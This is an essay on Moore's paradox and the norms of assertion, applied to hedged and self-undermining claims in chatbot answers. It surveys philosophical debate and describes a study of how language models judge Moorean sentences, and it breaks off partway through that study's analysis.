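# Moore's paradox and hedged claims in language model outputs

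## Assertion, hedging and Moore's paradox

Moore's paradox is that some sentences can be true and yet sound absurd when anyone sincerely says them. The usual example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in the 1940s, and philosophers have since used them as evidence about what speakers must believe or know before they make a claim. Chatbots built on large language models often give an answer and then say that it may be wrong, which looks similar to Moore's example.

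Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the Sydney Opera House and it replies, "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. I think its architect had already left the project by then. This may be inaccurate." A small notice under the input box, shown with every answer, also reads, "This assistant can make mistakes." The reply begins with a flat claim, and everything after it expresses doubt, but it is unclear about what or how much. "This may be inaccurate" might retract the date, weaken the claim without retracting it, or be a formality that changes nothing. A reader who wants to use the date in a school essay would want to know which of these is right.

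### Content and force

The content of a sentence is the proposition it expresses, and the force of an utterance is what the speaker does with that content. Someone who says "There is beer in the fridge" is normally claiming that there is, and someone who says "Is there beer in the fridge?" is asking whether that claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces the distinction between content and force to Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce. Peirce observed that people can affirm, deny, doubt, wish for or teach the same proposition.

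Conditionals show that uttering a sentence is not the same as asserting it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is, and the whole sentence can be true on a dry day. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that readers already apply this distinction to chatbots, since a false statement in answer to a factual question worries people more than the same statement in a short story they asked for.

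Assertion is the act of presenting a proposition as true and taking responsibility for it. The definition includes responsibility because a guess, or an out-of-date label on a bottle, also presents its content as true in some sense. Philosophers describe this responsibility in two ways. For Peirce, and later for William Alston, asserters open themselves to blame if the proposition turns out false and they have no good excuse. For Robert Brandom, asserters have to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, and hearers may repeat it and draw conclusions from it. John MacFarlane adds that asserters can escape this commitment only by withdrawing the claim.

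### Three norms

A norm of assertion is a rule stating what position a speaker must be in to assert something properly. Three candidates matter here, with "p" standing for any claim whatever:

- Knowledge norm: assert p only if you know that p.
- Belief norm: assert p only if you believe that p.
- Justification norm: assert p only if you have adequate grounds for p, whether or not you believe it.

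An assertion that breaks the norm is still an assertion. Liars assert things, which is why people can hold the lie against them.

The rules permit mostly the same everyday assertions but differ in borderline cases. Suppose a café clock has been stopped at 4.35 for days, and a customer who happens to look up at exactly 4.35 tells a friend the time. The customer believes it and has decent grounds for it, but is right only by luck, so most philosophers would say the customer does not know the time. The assertion breaks the knowledge norm but satisfies the other two. A speaker with only a strong hunch can satisfy the belief norm but neither of the others.

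### What Moore noticed

The paradox became famous through a remark in Moore's reply to Charles Stevenson on ethics, in *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore*, which Schilpp edited in 1942. Moore wanted to show that someone who says Brutus was right to stab Caesar may imply that they approve of the stabbing without asserting that they do. As a parallel, he imagined someone who says they went to the pictures last Tuesday and then adds "but I don't believe that I did." Moore called this "a perfectly absurd thing to say", although what the speaker asserts is logically possible.

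A Moorean sentence asserts p and denies that the speaker believes or knows p. Such a sentence can be true. "I went to the pictures on Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did" is true of anyone who went and has completely forgotten it. A friend can report the same fact without any oddity ("You went, but you don't believe that you did"), and so can the forgetful person, later and in the past tense. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, consider variants of this kind and find the absurdity only when speakers talk in their own voice about the present moment. Even then, the speaker has to be asserting. In one of their examples, a pupil, Robin, reads the sentence "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds, as a comment, "but I don't believe that." The words and content are those of a Moorean sentence, but they are not absurd here because Robin only read the first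 part, without the force of an assertion.

Moore's explanation separates what a speaker asserts from what the speaker implies by asserting it. The fact that I went to the pictures entails nothing about what I believe. But my saying so implies, in a looser sense, that I believe or know it, because we have all learned from experience that people who say such things nearly always do. (Moore allowed that lying is common, but still called it "vastly exceptional.") The second half of Moore's sentence then denies what the first half implied. This identifies the clash, but it seems too weak to explain why the sentence sounds so bad. An exception to a statistical regularity should sound surprising, and Moore's sentence sounds worse than that. A rule that speakers are supposed to follow might explain this better.

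### The belief form and the knowledge form

Moore found the same absurdity in two kinds of sentence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* presents together: "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do" and "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do." Both remain absurd when their halves are reversed. On the usual view, knowledge includes belief, so anyone who lacks the belief also lacks the knowledge, but plenty of people believe things they would not claim to know. Denying knowledge is therefore a weaker admission than denying belief, and the absurdity of the knowledge form is harder to explain.

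The knowledge norm explains it in a few steps. Suppose that a speaker asserts "p, but I don't know that p" and obeys the norm. The speaker then knows the whole sentence. Whoever knows a conjunction knows both halves of it, so the speaker knows that p, and also knows that they do not know that p. But nobody can know a falsehood. If the speaker knows that they do not know that p, then they do not know that p, and that contradicts the first half. Writing K for "the speaker knows that":

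K(p and not-Kp) → Kp and K(not-Kp) → Kp and not-Kp

The sentence "p and not-Kp" contains no contradiction, and it is true whenever p is a fact the speaker doesn't know. But the speaker cannot know it, so under the knowledge norm no speaker can properly assert it, even when it is true. The same reasoning applies to the belief form, because a speaker who knew that p would also believe it.

The belief norm explains a little less. Anyone who believes "p, but I don't believe that p" believes p, which makes the second half false. So a speaker who follows the norm in asserting the belief form always says something false, which is a fair explanation of why it sounds so bad. This explanation doesn't extend to the knowledge form, because someone can believe that it will rain and also believe that they don't strictly know it. That is an ordinary and rather modest state of mind, and the belief norm alone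 allows a speaker to report it. Defenders of the norm usually add that belief itself is subject to a standard of knowledge, and use this to explain why the knowledge form sounds odd.

Even the belief form can be a problem for the justification norm. Zheng and colleagues imagine a visitor on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and crossed safely many times, but who still steps back, expecting the glass to give way. This person has good grounds for saying that the skywalk is safe and equally good grounds for saying that they don't believe it, so both halves of the sentence satisfy the norm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey, who defend norms of roughly this kind, therefore try to explain in some other way why Moorean sentences sound wrong.

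The knowledge norm explains both forms with one argument and no additions, so this evidence favors it, though not decisively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that the same facts would follow if asserters merely represented themselves as knowing what they say, without any rule requiring them to know it.

### Three things a hedge might do

A hedge is an expression such as "I think" or "probably" that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim. Words that look like hedges do not always lower commitment.

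A retraction withdraws an earlier claim. A speaker who says "It opened in 1973. No, scrap that" leaves the hearer with no date. The speaker may have to apologise for the slip but no longer has to defend the claim that it opened in 1973.

In a weakened assertion, the speaker still offers the claim to the hearer but takes less responsibility for it. A standard example is "I think its architect had already left the project", which tells the user something about the architect but gives them less reason to complain if it is wrong than a flat statement would. Speakers can also weaken a claim after making it. Peter Unger noticed that speakers who are asked "How do you know?" often retreat from "p" to "I think that p", and that hearers take the weaker claim to replace the original. The speaker then withdraws the full-strength claim but still puts p forward tentatively.

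A disclaimer is a general statement about the source or liability and does not change the force of any particular claim. A railway company may disclaim liability for errors at the foot of a timetable, but it still asserts that the train leaves at 9.14.

In the Opera House answer, "I think" looks like weakening, and the notice under the box looks like a disclaimer. "This may be inaccurate" is harder to classify because "this" could refer to the remark about the architect or to the whole answer. If it refers to the remark, it adds a second hedge to a claim that already had one. If it refers to the whole answer, it also withdraws some of the backing for the date, which was stated without a hedge two sentences earlier.

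### Four tests

Four questions help to sort such cases. They do not always give the same verdict.

A speaker is still putting p forward if the hearer may repeat p and reason from it, and if the speaker would owe some explanation for contradicting it a moment later. This test is based on the responsibility side of Brandom's account. It identifies retractions well but does not separate weakened assertions from disclaimers, since the speaker still puts p forward in both.

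One way to test what a hedge does to a claim is to add "indeed, I know that p". After a flat claim, the addition sounds redundant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "John is in his office, I know", which is odd in a way that "John is in his office, I believe" is not. One explanation is that the flat claim already represents the speaker as knowing, although some critics find that explanation incomplete. After "This may be inaccurate", the addition clashes with the hedge. After "I think", it is acceptable, but "I think the architect had left; indeed, I know it" sounds like a speaker moving to a stronger claim, so "I think" must have expressed a weaker one. After "This assistant can make mistakes", the addition neither clashes nor strengthens the claim, because a fallible source can still know the date of an opening.

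If a hedge's wording varies with the particular claim, that is a sign that the words bear on the claim. In the example, "I think" goes with the architect and not with the date, which gives the user some idea of what to check first. The notice is the same under answers about opera houses and drug doses, so it cannot help anyone tell which of two sentences is less reliable. Variation is not conclusive, because a phrase could come and go for reasons of style that have nothing to do with how reliable the claim is.

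The last question is who is answerable if p is false. A human speaker usually is, and a hedge reduces the blame without passing it to anyone else. With a chatbot, it is unclear who is answerable even without a hedge. Williams and Bayne discuss Philip Nickel's proposal, which compares machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter does the talking, and the father answers for what she says. On that model a company or a person answers for the chatbot, though Nickel allows that sometimes nobody does. Williams and Bayne reply that speech by proxy normally has an obvious principal, such as the father. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also thinks that the proxy model leaves a gap in responsibility. Responsibility then seems to fall on the chatbot itself, and Löhr thinks we must either deny that these machines really speak or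 broaden the notion of responsibility until it fits them.

Clear cases of each role should come out as follows.

| Role | Is p still on offer? | Adding "indeed, I know that p" | Does the wording vary with the claim? | Who is answerable if p is false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction | No | Clashes | Yes, it picks out one earlier claim | Nobody from then on; the speaker for the original slip |
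| Weakened assertion | Yes | Clashes, or sounds like a step up | Usually | The speaker, to a lesser degree |
| Disclaimer | Yes | No clash | No | Whoever was answerable before, unless the disclaimer succeeds in shifting liability |

Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current systems do not, because the people who deal with them cannot sanction them, while Williams and Bayne consider them borderline cases, or "proto-assertors". The tests don't require an answer, because they concern how people use and understand a chatbot's sentences, such as whether the student with the essay writes down 1973 or looks it up.

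## "It is true, but I don't know that it is": when a chatbot denies knowing what it says

Suppose the student with the essay asks the chatbot how it knows that the Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. The chatbot replies that it doesn't know this, since it only produces likely text, and then repeats the claim. Together, its answers amount to "It opened in 1973, but I don't know that it did." Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, gives a human version, in which a speaker says that it is raining, admits when asked that they don't know this, and then adds "Still, it's raining." Benton thinks that one explanation should cover both this conversation and Moore's single sentence, and that the knowledge norm provides it.

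### From the odd sentence to the norm

The argument first requires ruling out two simpler explanations of why the sentence sounds wrong, that it contradicts itself and that it is merely unexpected. The sentence isn't a contradiction, because it sounds fine after "if", as in "If it's raining and I don't know it, I'll get wet." Against the second explanation, Benton offers "Beyoncé is a vegetarian chipmunk", which is very surprising but easy to understand.

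A better explanation starts from the earlier proof that nobody can know the whole sentence, because knowing it would mean both knowing and not knowing that p. The proof relies on no norm and works for every p and every speaker. It would hold for a chatbot in any sense of "know" in which whoever knows a conjunction knows both halves and nobody knows a falsehood. The norm against asserting what one doesn't know is needed only afterwards, to conclude that speakers must not assert the sentence.

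Most breaches of the norm sound fine, so the breach alone doesn't explain why the Moorean sentence sounds so bad. "It is raining" sounds normal from someone who has no idea whether it is, until the hearer finds out. With the Moorean sentence, the hearer can tell from the words alone that the speaker has broken the norm, which is probably why it sounds so bad. Weaker norms have more trouble explaining this. As Benton points out, someone could have good grounds for believing that it is raining and also for believing that they don't know it, so a norm that requires only good grounds would allow them to say both.

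Benton also collects evidence from ordinary conversation. People use "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" to ask for the same thing, which makes sense if only someone who knows should answer. People who decline to answer say "I don't know" or "I can't say", as if they may answer only if they know. Hearers can challenge a claim with "How do you know?", more sharply with "Do you know that?", and more sharply still with "You don't know that!" On Benton's account, the challenges get sharper because the hearer moves from questioning the speaker's authority to rejecting it.

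Another argument, which Benton takes from Jonathan Adler, concerns how people reason together. Someone says that Miss Scarlett did the murder or the weapon was a wrench, allowing for both. A hearer replies that the wrench was too heavy for Miss Scarlett. This removes one way in which the claim could have been true, so if the speaker had only thought the claim probable, it should now seem less probable. Suppose the chances were 30 percent for Miss Scarlett without the wrench, 30 percent for the wrench without Miss Scarlett, 30 percent for both and 10 percent for neither. The claim would fall from 90 percent to about 86. Yet people don't hear the reply as an objection. They treat the original claim as settled and use the reply to narrow it down, as they would if the speaker knew it. (A critic could answer that people easily ignore a drop of four points.)

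Fileva and Brakel (2018), in *Just another article on Moore's paradox, but we don't believe that*, offer cases in which they think a person can rationally assert a Moorean sentence. They rely on the difference between the conditions for ascribing a belief to oneself and those for making a claim about the world. The visitor who calls the glass skywalk safe but still expects it to break is a case of this sort. Such cases mainly challenge the belief form of the paradox. A similar case for the knowledge form would need a speaker who sincerely denies knowing something but is still right to state it flatly.

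If the knowledge norm applies to chatbots, a chatbot that doesn't know when the Opera House opened broke the norm as soon as it wrote "1973" without a hedge. That breach is the main thing wrong with its answers to the student, and its admission only revealed it.

### Representing knowledge and requiring it

This evidence could support either of two theses, which Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, calls K-representation and K-norm. K-representation is the thesis that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it. K-norm is the thesis that people may assert only what they know. The first can be true without the second. Similarly, a customer who orders "the usual" in a café represents themselves as a regular, and a stranger who does so will confuse the staff but won't break any rule.

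Benton uses the linguistic evidence to argue for K-representation, then argues that K-norm best explains it. His argument follows Timothy Williamson, who compared asserting with giving orders. Only people with authority may give orders, so anyone who gives one represents themselves as having that authority. Likewise, if only people who know that p may assert p, anyone who asserts p represents themselves as knowing it.

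Graham grants that the norm would explain the representation, but objects that other things might explain it too. For example, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk proposes that a flat sentence such as "Whales are mammals" contains a silent "I know" where speakers sometimes add "I think" or "I believe" aloud. The silent phrase signals something about the speaker but doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. "Whales are mammals, but I don't know they are" then sounds contradictory because the silent "I know" conflicts with the spoken denial. This explanation relies on grammar rather than on a rule about what people may assert. Part of the support for it is that some languages have evidentials, obligatory markers that convey how the speaker knows something, which suggests that English might have a silent equivalent.

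Benton remarks that one could combine the proposal with a knowledge norm. But if the silent "I know" already explains how these sentences sound, their sound gives no reason to add the norm. Graham also has some sympathy for critics who doubt K-representation itself. When a speaker has answered "How do you know?" with excellent reasons, nobody goes on to ask "Yes, but how do you *know*?", so perhaps hearers were only asking for reasons.

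Graham concludes that an argument for K-norm needs evidence about what people permit. John Turri had already looked for such evidence in an experiment published in 2013. Participants read about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember and keeps a very accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she has a certain Rolex, and the inventory lists one. Half the participants learned that the inventory was right, and half that this was one of the rare cases where it was wrong. Turri then asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. When the inventory was wrong, more than 80 percent said she should not, compared with 3 percent when it was right. Turri concluded that people expect assertions to be true, however good the speaker's evidence is. The knowledge norm also implies that assertions should be true, since nobody can know a falsehood.

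Graham objects that "should" can refer to a rule or to what would serve Maria's aims. Maria wants to tell the truth, and saying that she has the watch would not achieve that, even if it broke no rule. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann repeated the experiment, and 180 of their 202 participants said that Maria should not say it. They then asked these 180 people why, and half of them had to choose between two explanations. In that half, 64 percent answered that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth but would not break a rule, and 35 percent that she would also break a rule.

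This weakens Turri's evidence considerably, although a third of those people did think a rule was involved, and people's explanations of their own answers are not always reliable. Graham also cites experiments by Markus Kneer and others as evidence against any norm that requires truth. If that is right, the knowledge norm does not describe what people demand of each other, even if K-representation is true.

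### Is assertion weak?

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, reject the K-norm and also doubt that assertion in general represents the speaker as knowing. They think people may properly assert things they don't know, and sometimes things that are probably false. In one example, John is bringing takeaway, and Liam thinks it 55 percent likely to be Indian and 25 percent likely to be Chinese, with the rest split between Thai and Italian. If someone asks Liam what John will bring, "He'll bring Indian" is an ordinary answer. A gala host with 98 acceptances may likewise say that 98 guests are coming. If each guest independently has a 1 percent chance of dropping out, the chance that all of them will come is about 37 percent.

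Mandelkern and Dorst also note that someone who heard Liam could say "Liam thinks John will bring Indian", but it would be strange to report, on that basis alone, that Liam takes himself to know it. Their own rule is to say the strongest thing you believe about the question at hand, and they understand belief as a kind of best guess. A good guess balances accuracy against informativeness. "John will bring something" is almost certain to be true, but it doesn't help anyone choose a wine.

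If assertion is this weak, the Moorean sentence needs another explanation, and Mandelkern and Dorst argue that the knowledge norm never explained it properly. They imagine a game show contestant who is asked when the Seven Years' War started and says they know only that it was in the 1700s. The host insists on a guess, so the contestant says "The war started in 1760." (It started in 1756.) That is fine to say in the circumstances, and so is "I don't know whether the war started in 1760" if the host asks. But the contestant still can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." The plain guess and the combined sentence both break the knowledge norm in the same way, by asserting something the contestant doesn't know, so the norm doesn't explain why only the combined sentence sounds wrong.

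The game show example is also a problem for the silent "I know". Van Elswyk's proposal implies that the contestant's guess includes that phrase, but the contestant could not say it aloud.

Their other argument uses sentences that deny something stronger than knowledge. "The butternut squash are in aisle 4, but I'm not absolutely certain" sounds wrong to them, and so does "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost." For the norm to explain these in the same way, it would have to require absolute certainty, and a shop assistant could then hardly ever tell anyone where the squash is. This argument depends on all these sentences being bad for the same reason. Some readers will probably find the Miriam sentence much milder than Moore's original, or not odd at all, and could explain it separately.

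Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively suggest a different rule, which they call Epistemic Posturing. While asserting p, a speaker should "act as if you are absolutely certain of p". They compare this with giving orders. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" sounds odd, though nobody thinks people may give only orders that others will obey. Perhaps people who give orders have to act as if they expect obedience, and people who assert things have to act as if they are certain.

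The pretence lasts only as long as the assertion. The contestant may therefore say "The war started in 1760" and add, in a separate sentence, "I don't know if that's right, but it's my best guess!" Mandelkern and Dorst admit that they don't know why such a rule would exist and that, for now, it only describes the pattern. This counts against the rule, because the point of a knowledge norm is easier to see, given that hearers want to rely on what others tell them.

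Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that the contestant is guessing, not asserting, because the host's request changes the force of the words, as reading from a worksheet did for Robin. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that these defenders need a way to tell assertions from guesses. If they define an assertion as whatever falls under a strong norm, the norm is true by definition.

Responsibility may provide the distinction they ask for. People who assert something vouch for it, but a contestant who has to guess does not, so a viewer who copied 1760 into an essay could not fairly complain if it was wrong. By this criterion, the game show guess is not an assertion and therefore not a counterexample to the knowledge norm. The criterion doesn't make the norm true by definition, because it leaves open whether people must know a claim before vouching for it. Liam's answer is harder to dismiss,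 since a friend who bought beer to go with a curry might be mildly annoyed with him if he was wrong.

The reply still doesn't explain why the contestant's combined sentence sounds wrong. Someone who is only guessing doesn't claim to know, so they should be able to add that they don't know without sounding wrong. Perhaps adding "but I don't know" to the same sentence makes hearers treat the guess as a real claim. Without an explanation like this, the Moorean sentence is weaker evidence for the knowledge norm than it seems.

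Whether the denial stands in a separate sentence matters for chatbots too. If the chatbot had written, "It opened in 1973. I don't know if that's right, but it's my best guess," it would have made a weakened assertion. The student would still have a date to work with, but only as a guess, and "indeed, I know it did" would clash with what the chatbot wrote.

The answer at the start of this section is harder to classify. The chatbot repeated the date without a hedge, so it did not retract it. Its reason for not knowing, that it only produces likely text, would apply equally to everything it writes. In that respect the denial resembles a disclaimer, and it gives the student no reason to doubt this date more than any other. Unlike a disclaimer, though, it clashes with "indeed, I know that it opened in 1973." The student could reasonably treat the answer as a weakened assertion and look the date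 up, but the chatbot's wording doesn't settle whether it is one.

### When ChatGPT produces the sentence

Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández (2026), in *Moore perspective-taking*, tested how acceptable people find Moorean sentences in six experiments with 600 participants. The experiments used a seven-point scale, according to Zheng and colleagues. Participants rated sentences like "It is raining, but I don't think that" as more acceptable than contradictions like "It is raining, but it isn't", but less acceptable than ordinary sentences like "It is raining, but it's okay." The ranking was the same whether the Moorean sentence came from a person or an artificial agent such as ChatGPT.

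In the raining example, the speaker denies believing the claim. Denying knowledge is a weaker admission, so people might be more lenient towards "but I don't know that". The result therefore applies to that form only by analogy.

People accept some sentences that make a claim and deny a matching attitude. In a preregistered study of moral sentences with 1,200 participants, Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner found that people largely accept calling an action wrong while denying that one disapproves of it (announced by Bauer, 2026, in *Talk*). So the low ratings for Moorean sentences are probably related to belief in particular.

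Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández also found that ratings rise when the first half of the sentence expresses a perspective other than the speaker's. In their example, "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't," the first half gives the scheduled time, and the speaker can disagree with the schedule. Several features can cause this shift in perspective, but the shifted sentences were still less acceptable than ordinary ones. They conclude that the oddity is a by-product of mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think. On this view, hearers of a normal Moorean sentence attribute a belief to the speaker and then hear the speaker deny it. Hearers of the train sentence attribute less to the speaker.

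Readers could treat much of what a chatbot writes the way they treat the timetable. A chatbot that has just searched the web may only be passing on what some page said about the Opera House. If participants had taken ChatGPT's statements this way, they should have been more lenient towards its Moorean sentences. The shared ranking does not rule out some leniency, because the train sentences also stayed below the ordinary ones. Finding out would require comparing the ratings themselves for ChatGPT and for people, not just their order. But the ranking does count against the simpler idea that people think a machine has no beliefs and therefore see nothing strange when it says so. If that were right, ChatGPT's Moorean sentences should have been about as acceptable as "It is raining, but it's okay."

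A preprint, *How humans process language (they think) is machine generated*, reports a related finding from two experiments. People believed the content of sentences presented as AI-generated, even when they considered the source unreliable. They also accepted what these sentences presupposed. For instance, "The architect's resignation surprised Sydney" takes for granted that the architect resigned, and a reader who hadn't heard about the resignation will often accept it. Participants responded in much the same way to an unreliable human source.

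So the student might consider the chatbot unreliable and still come to believe that the Opera House opened in 1973. The outcome is less clear if the chatbot itself denies knowing the date, because an explicit denial next to the claim may have more effect than a reader's general doubts about the source.

Both studies are evidence about how readers interpret chatbot sentences, but neither shows that a norm of assertion applies to chatbots. Readers learned to interpret language from human speakers, and they may apply the same habits to any text that looks like speech. A fortune cookie with the message "You will travel, but I don't know that you will" would also sound odd, even though fortune cookies aren't subject to norms. Given Graham's distinction, acceptability ratings bear on what speakers represent about themselves and only indirectly on what they are permitted to say. Even a good argument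 that people must know what they assert would not settle whether chatbots must too.

Graham understands norms of assertion as social norms, which exist where people expect certain behaviour of each other and blame those who fall short. Turri's experiment could be adapted to look for such a norm by replacing Maria with a chatbot that gives a flat answer which its sources support but which turns out to be false. Researchers would ask participants whether the chatbot was allowed to give that answer, avoiding the word "should", and whom they blame for the mistake. If most participants said it was not allowed and blamed the chatbot rather than the company behind it, that would be fairly direct evidence that they hold chatbots to a norm requiring truth. To test for a knowledge norm, the researchers would also need a case in which the chatbot is right only by luck, like the customer who looked at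 the stopped clock.

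## How language models judge Moorean sentences

Zheng and colleagues published the first test of Moore's paradox on language models in October 2026. They tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, as well as Claude Haiku 5.5, a small proprietary model from Anthropic.

The test used 200 simple claims, each continued in three ways:

- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
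- Coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- Contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

In each prompt, the researchers told the model that someone called Robin had made the statement and asked whether what Robin said made sense. They worded this question in five ways and averaged the answers. They also collected ratings on a seven-point scale, which gave similar results. They tested every model twice, once with an immediate answer and once with "reasoning", where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

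The models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, the same order in which people rank them. A model that checked only whether both halves could be true together would have accepted the Moorean sentences about as often as the coherent ones, and one that classed them as contradictions would have accepted them least often.

Only Haiku with reasoning departed from this order. In the sample of its reasoning that the researchers later analysed, it rejected every Moorean sentence presented without a context, so a contradiction could not rank lower. Reasoning made all four families stricter, but by very different amounts. With reasoning, the Qwen models also rejected the Moorean sentences, while K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

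### Rewording the sentence and reading it aloud

Philosophers have often published sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", so a model may have learned only that this string of words is bad. Small changes in wording have often disrupted models' performance on tests of what a character believes, as Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Zheng and colleagues therefore reworded the second half ("but I don't think it is") or put a harmless remark between the halves, such as "the back gate is closed too".

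A model that had memorised only the familiar wording should have accepted the new versions more often. No model family did, although a few individual models, such as Gemma 31B and Haiku without reasoning, accepted "but I don't think it is" more often than the original, possibly because that phrase can mean "I think it isn't".

The next test used the same sentence in two situations. In one, a teacher asks for a comment and Robin asserts the whole Moorean sentence. In the other, the worksheet case described earlier, Robin only reads out the first half. The test also included two control sentences to check whether the worksheet made models more lenient towards anything Robin might say. One was the coherent sentence, and the other was "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is Moorean but has no half that Robin could be reading out.

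| Sentence | Change in acceptance, with reasoning | Change in acceptance, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half read from the worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| Coherent | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 points | +10 points |

The sentence about Robin's turn is the more useful control, because models already accepted most coherent sentences and could accept few more. Their judgments of the Robin sentence changed little, which suggests that they responded to the difference between reading and asserting, and did so more clearly with reasoning.

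The models could still have passed both tests by recalling discussions of Moore's paradox, without working out anything about Robin. Those discussions often include the point that the absurdity disappears when nobody is asserting anything, and Qwen and Haiku named Moore in more than 89 percent of their reasoning traces (the written steps before the answer) in these two tests.

### The Rational Speech Act model

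To test whether the language models worked it out, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act model, which Noah Goodman and Michael Frank set out in 2016. It describes how a listener can learn more from a sentence than its literal meaning by asking why the speaker chose it. If someone says "I ate some of the biscuits", most people conclude that a few remain. The sentence would also be true if the speaker had eaten them all, but then the speaker would probably have said "all".

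The model has three parts. A *literal listener* discards every situation in which the sentence is false and divides its probability among the rest. A *speaker* knows the situation and prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to it, so a sentence that is true in few situations beats one that is true in many. A *pragmatic listener* hears the sentence and asks in which situations this speaker would have said it. With s for the situation and u for the sentence, the calculation is:

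Literal listener: L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × (1 if u is true in s, otherwise 0)

Speaker: S1(u | s) ∝ L0(s | u)

Pragmatic listener: L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

P(s) is how likely the situation was before anyone spoke, and "∝" means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

### A worked example with four situations

In Zheng and colleagues' example, Robin can say "p", "not p", "I don't know whether p" or the Moorean "p, but I don't believe that p". Robin is in one of four situations, all equally likely at the start. The names in the first column are only labels.

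| Situation | Is p true? | Robin's evidence | Robin believes | What Robin does | Is the Moorean sentence acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Yes | For p | p | Asserts | No |
| Uninformed | Yes | None | Neither | Asserts | No |
| Skywalk | Yes | For p | Not p | Asserts | Yes |
| Worksheet | No | Against p | Not p | Reads "p" aloud | Yes |

Suppose first that Robin may say anything true. "p" is true in three situations, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/3. The Moorean sentence and "I don't know whether p" are each true only in the uninformed and skywalk situations, so after hearing either sentence the listener gives each of those situations a probability of 1/2.

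An uninformed Robin could truthfully say any of these three sentences. Their weights are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, which total 4/3. Dividing each weight by this total gives a probability of 0.25 for "p" and about 0.38 for each of the others. The figures are the same in the skywalk situation. An informed Robin can truthfully say only "p", so says it with probability 1.

The pragmatic listener can now infer more than the literal one. On hearing "p", it compares 1, 0.25 and 0.25 and raises the probability that Robin is informed from 0.33 to 0.67, because an uninformed Robin would more likely have said something else.

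On hearing the Moorean sentence, though, the pragmatic listener assigns a probability of 0.50 each to the uninformed situation and the skywalk. The uninformed situation is Moore's classic case, where the sentence is supposed to be absurd. The worksheet gets a probability of 0 because p is false there and this speaker never says anything false, even though the sentence is fine in that situation.

Zheng and colleagues fix this by basing what the speaker may say on norms. Someone reading aloud may say what is on the page whether or not it is true, so in the worksheet situation Robin can now say "p" or the Moorean sentence. The two sentences still have weights of 1/3 and 1/2, so their probabilities are 0.40 and 0.60.

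For assertions, the researchers try the justification norm and the belief norm. Both forbid an uninformed Robin to say the Moorean sentence, since Robin has neither grounds for p nor a belief in it. The norms differ on the skywalk. The justification norm allows Robin to say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", because the inspection results support the first half. The belief norm forbids this but allows "The skywalk isn't safe", which is false and goes against the evidence. A pragmatic listener who expects the justification norm will therefore think a Moorean sentence comes from the skywalk or the worksheet, while a listener who expects the belief norm will think it can only come from the worksheet.

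Zheng and colleagues count this in favour of the justification norm, because they hold that the Moorean sentence is acceptable on the skywalk. Defenders of the other norms could deny that it is. The example also leaves out the knowledge norm, which would forbid both sentences on the skywalk. Robin doesn't know that the skywalk is safe, because Robin doesn't believe it, and can't know that it is unsafe, because it is safe.

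### What the models expect Robin to say

The researchers then compared the models with these idealised speakers. They asked the models why Robin might have said each of the four sentences, collected about 10,500 suggestions per sentence and sorted them into 12 situations, such as Robin teasing a worried friend or being exhausted and saying the wrong sentence by mistake. For each situation, every model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each sentence. The researchers turned each model's ratings into probabilities, which define that model's simulated speaker.

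The speakers simulated by Qwen, Gemma and Haiku fitted the belief norm best. On the skywalk, Haiku with reasoning gave 0.61 to "not p", 0.20 to "I don't know whether p", 0.12 to "p" and 0.07 to the Moorean sentence. With reasoning, K2's simulated speakers fitted both norms equally well, and three of the four K2 models treated the Moorean sentence as something Robin might say on the skywalk. In the uninformed situation, no model treated it as something Robin would say.

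This result only weakly supports the description "follows a belief norm." The prompt stated what Robin believed, and the question was how likely Robin was to say something. Sincere people mostly say what they believe, so a model could predict "The skywalk isn't safe" without judging whether Robin is entitled to say it. Graham similarly objected to inferring norms from how assertions sound. Asking whether Robin *may* say the sentence would have provided better evidence.

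### Whether the models reason from that speaker

In a separate prompt, each model read one of Robin's sentences and rated how likely each of the 12 situations was. If the models interpreted sentences as the Rational Speech Act model describes, these ratings should follow from what their own simulated speakers would say in each situation. A situation in which the speaker would never say the Moorean sentence should be ruled out once Robin has said it.

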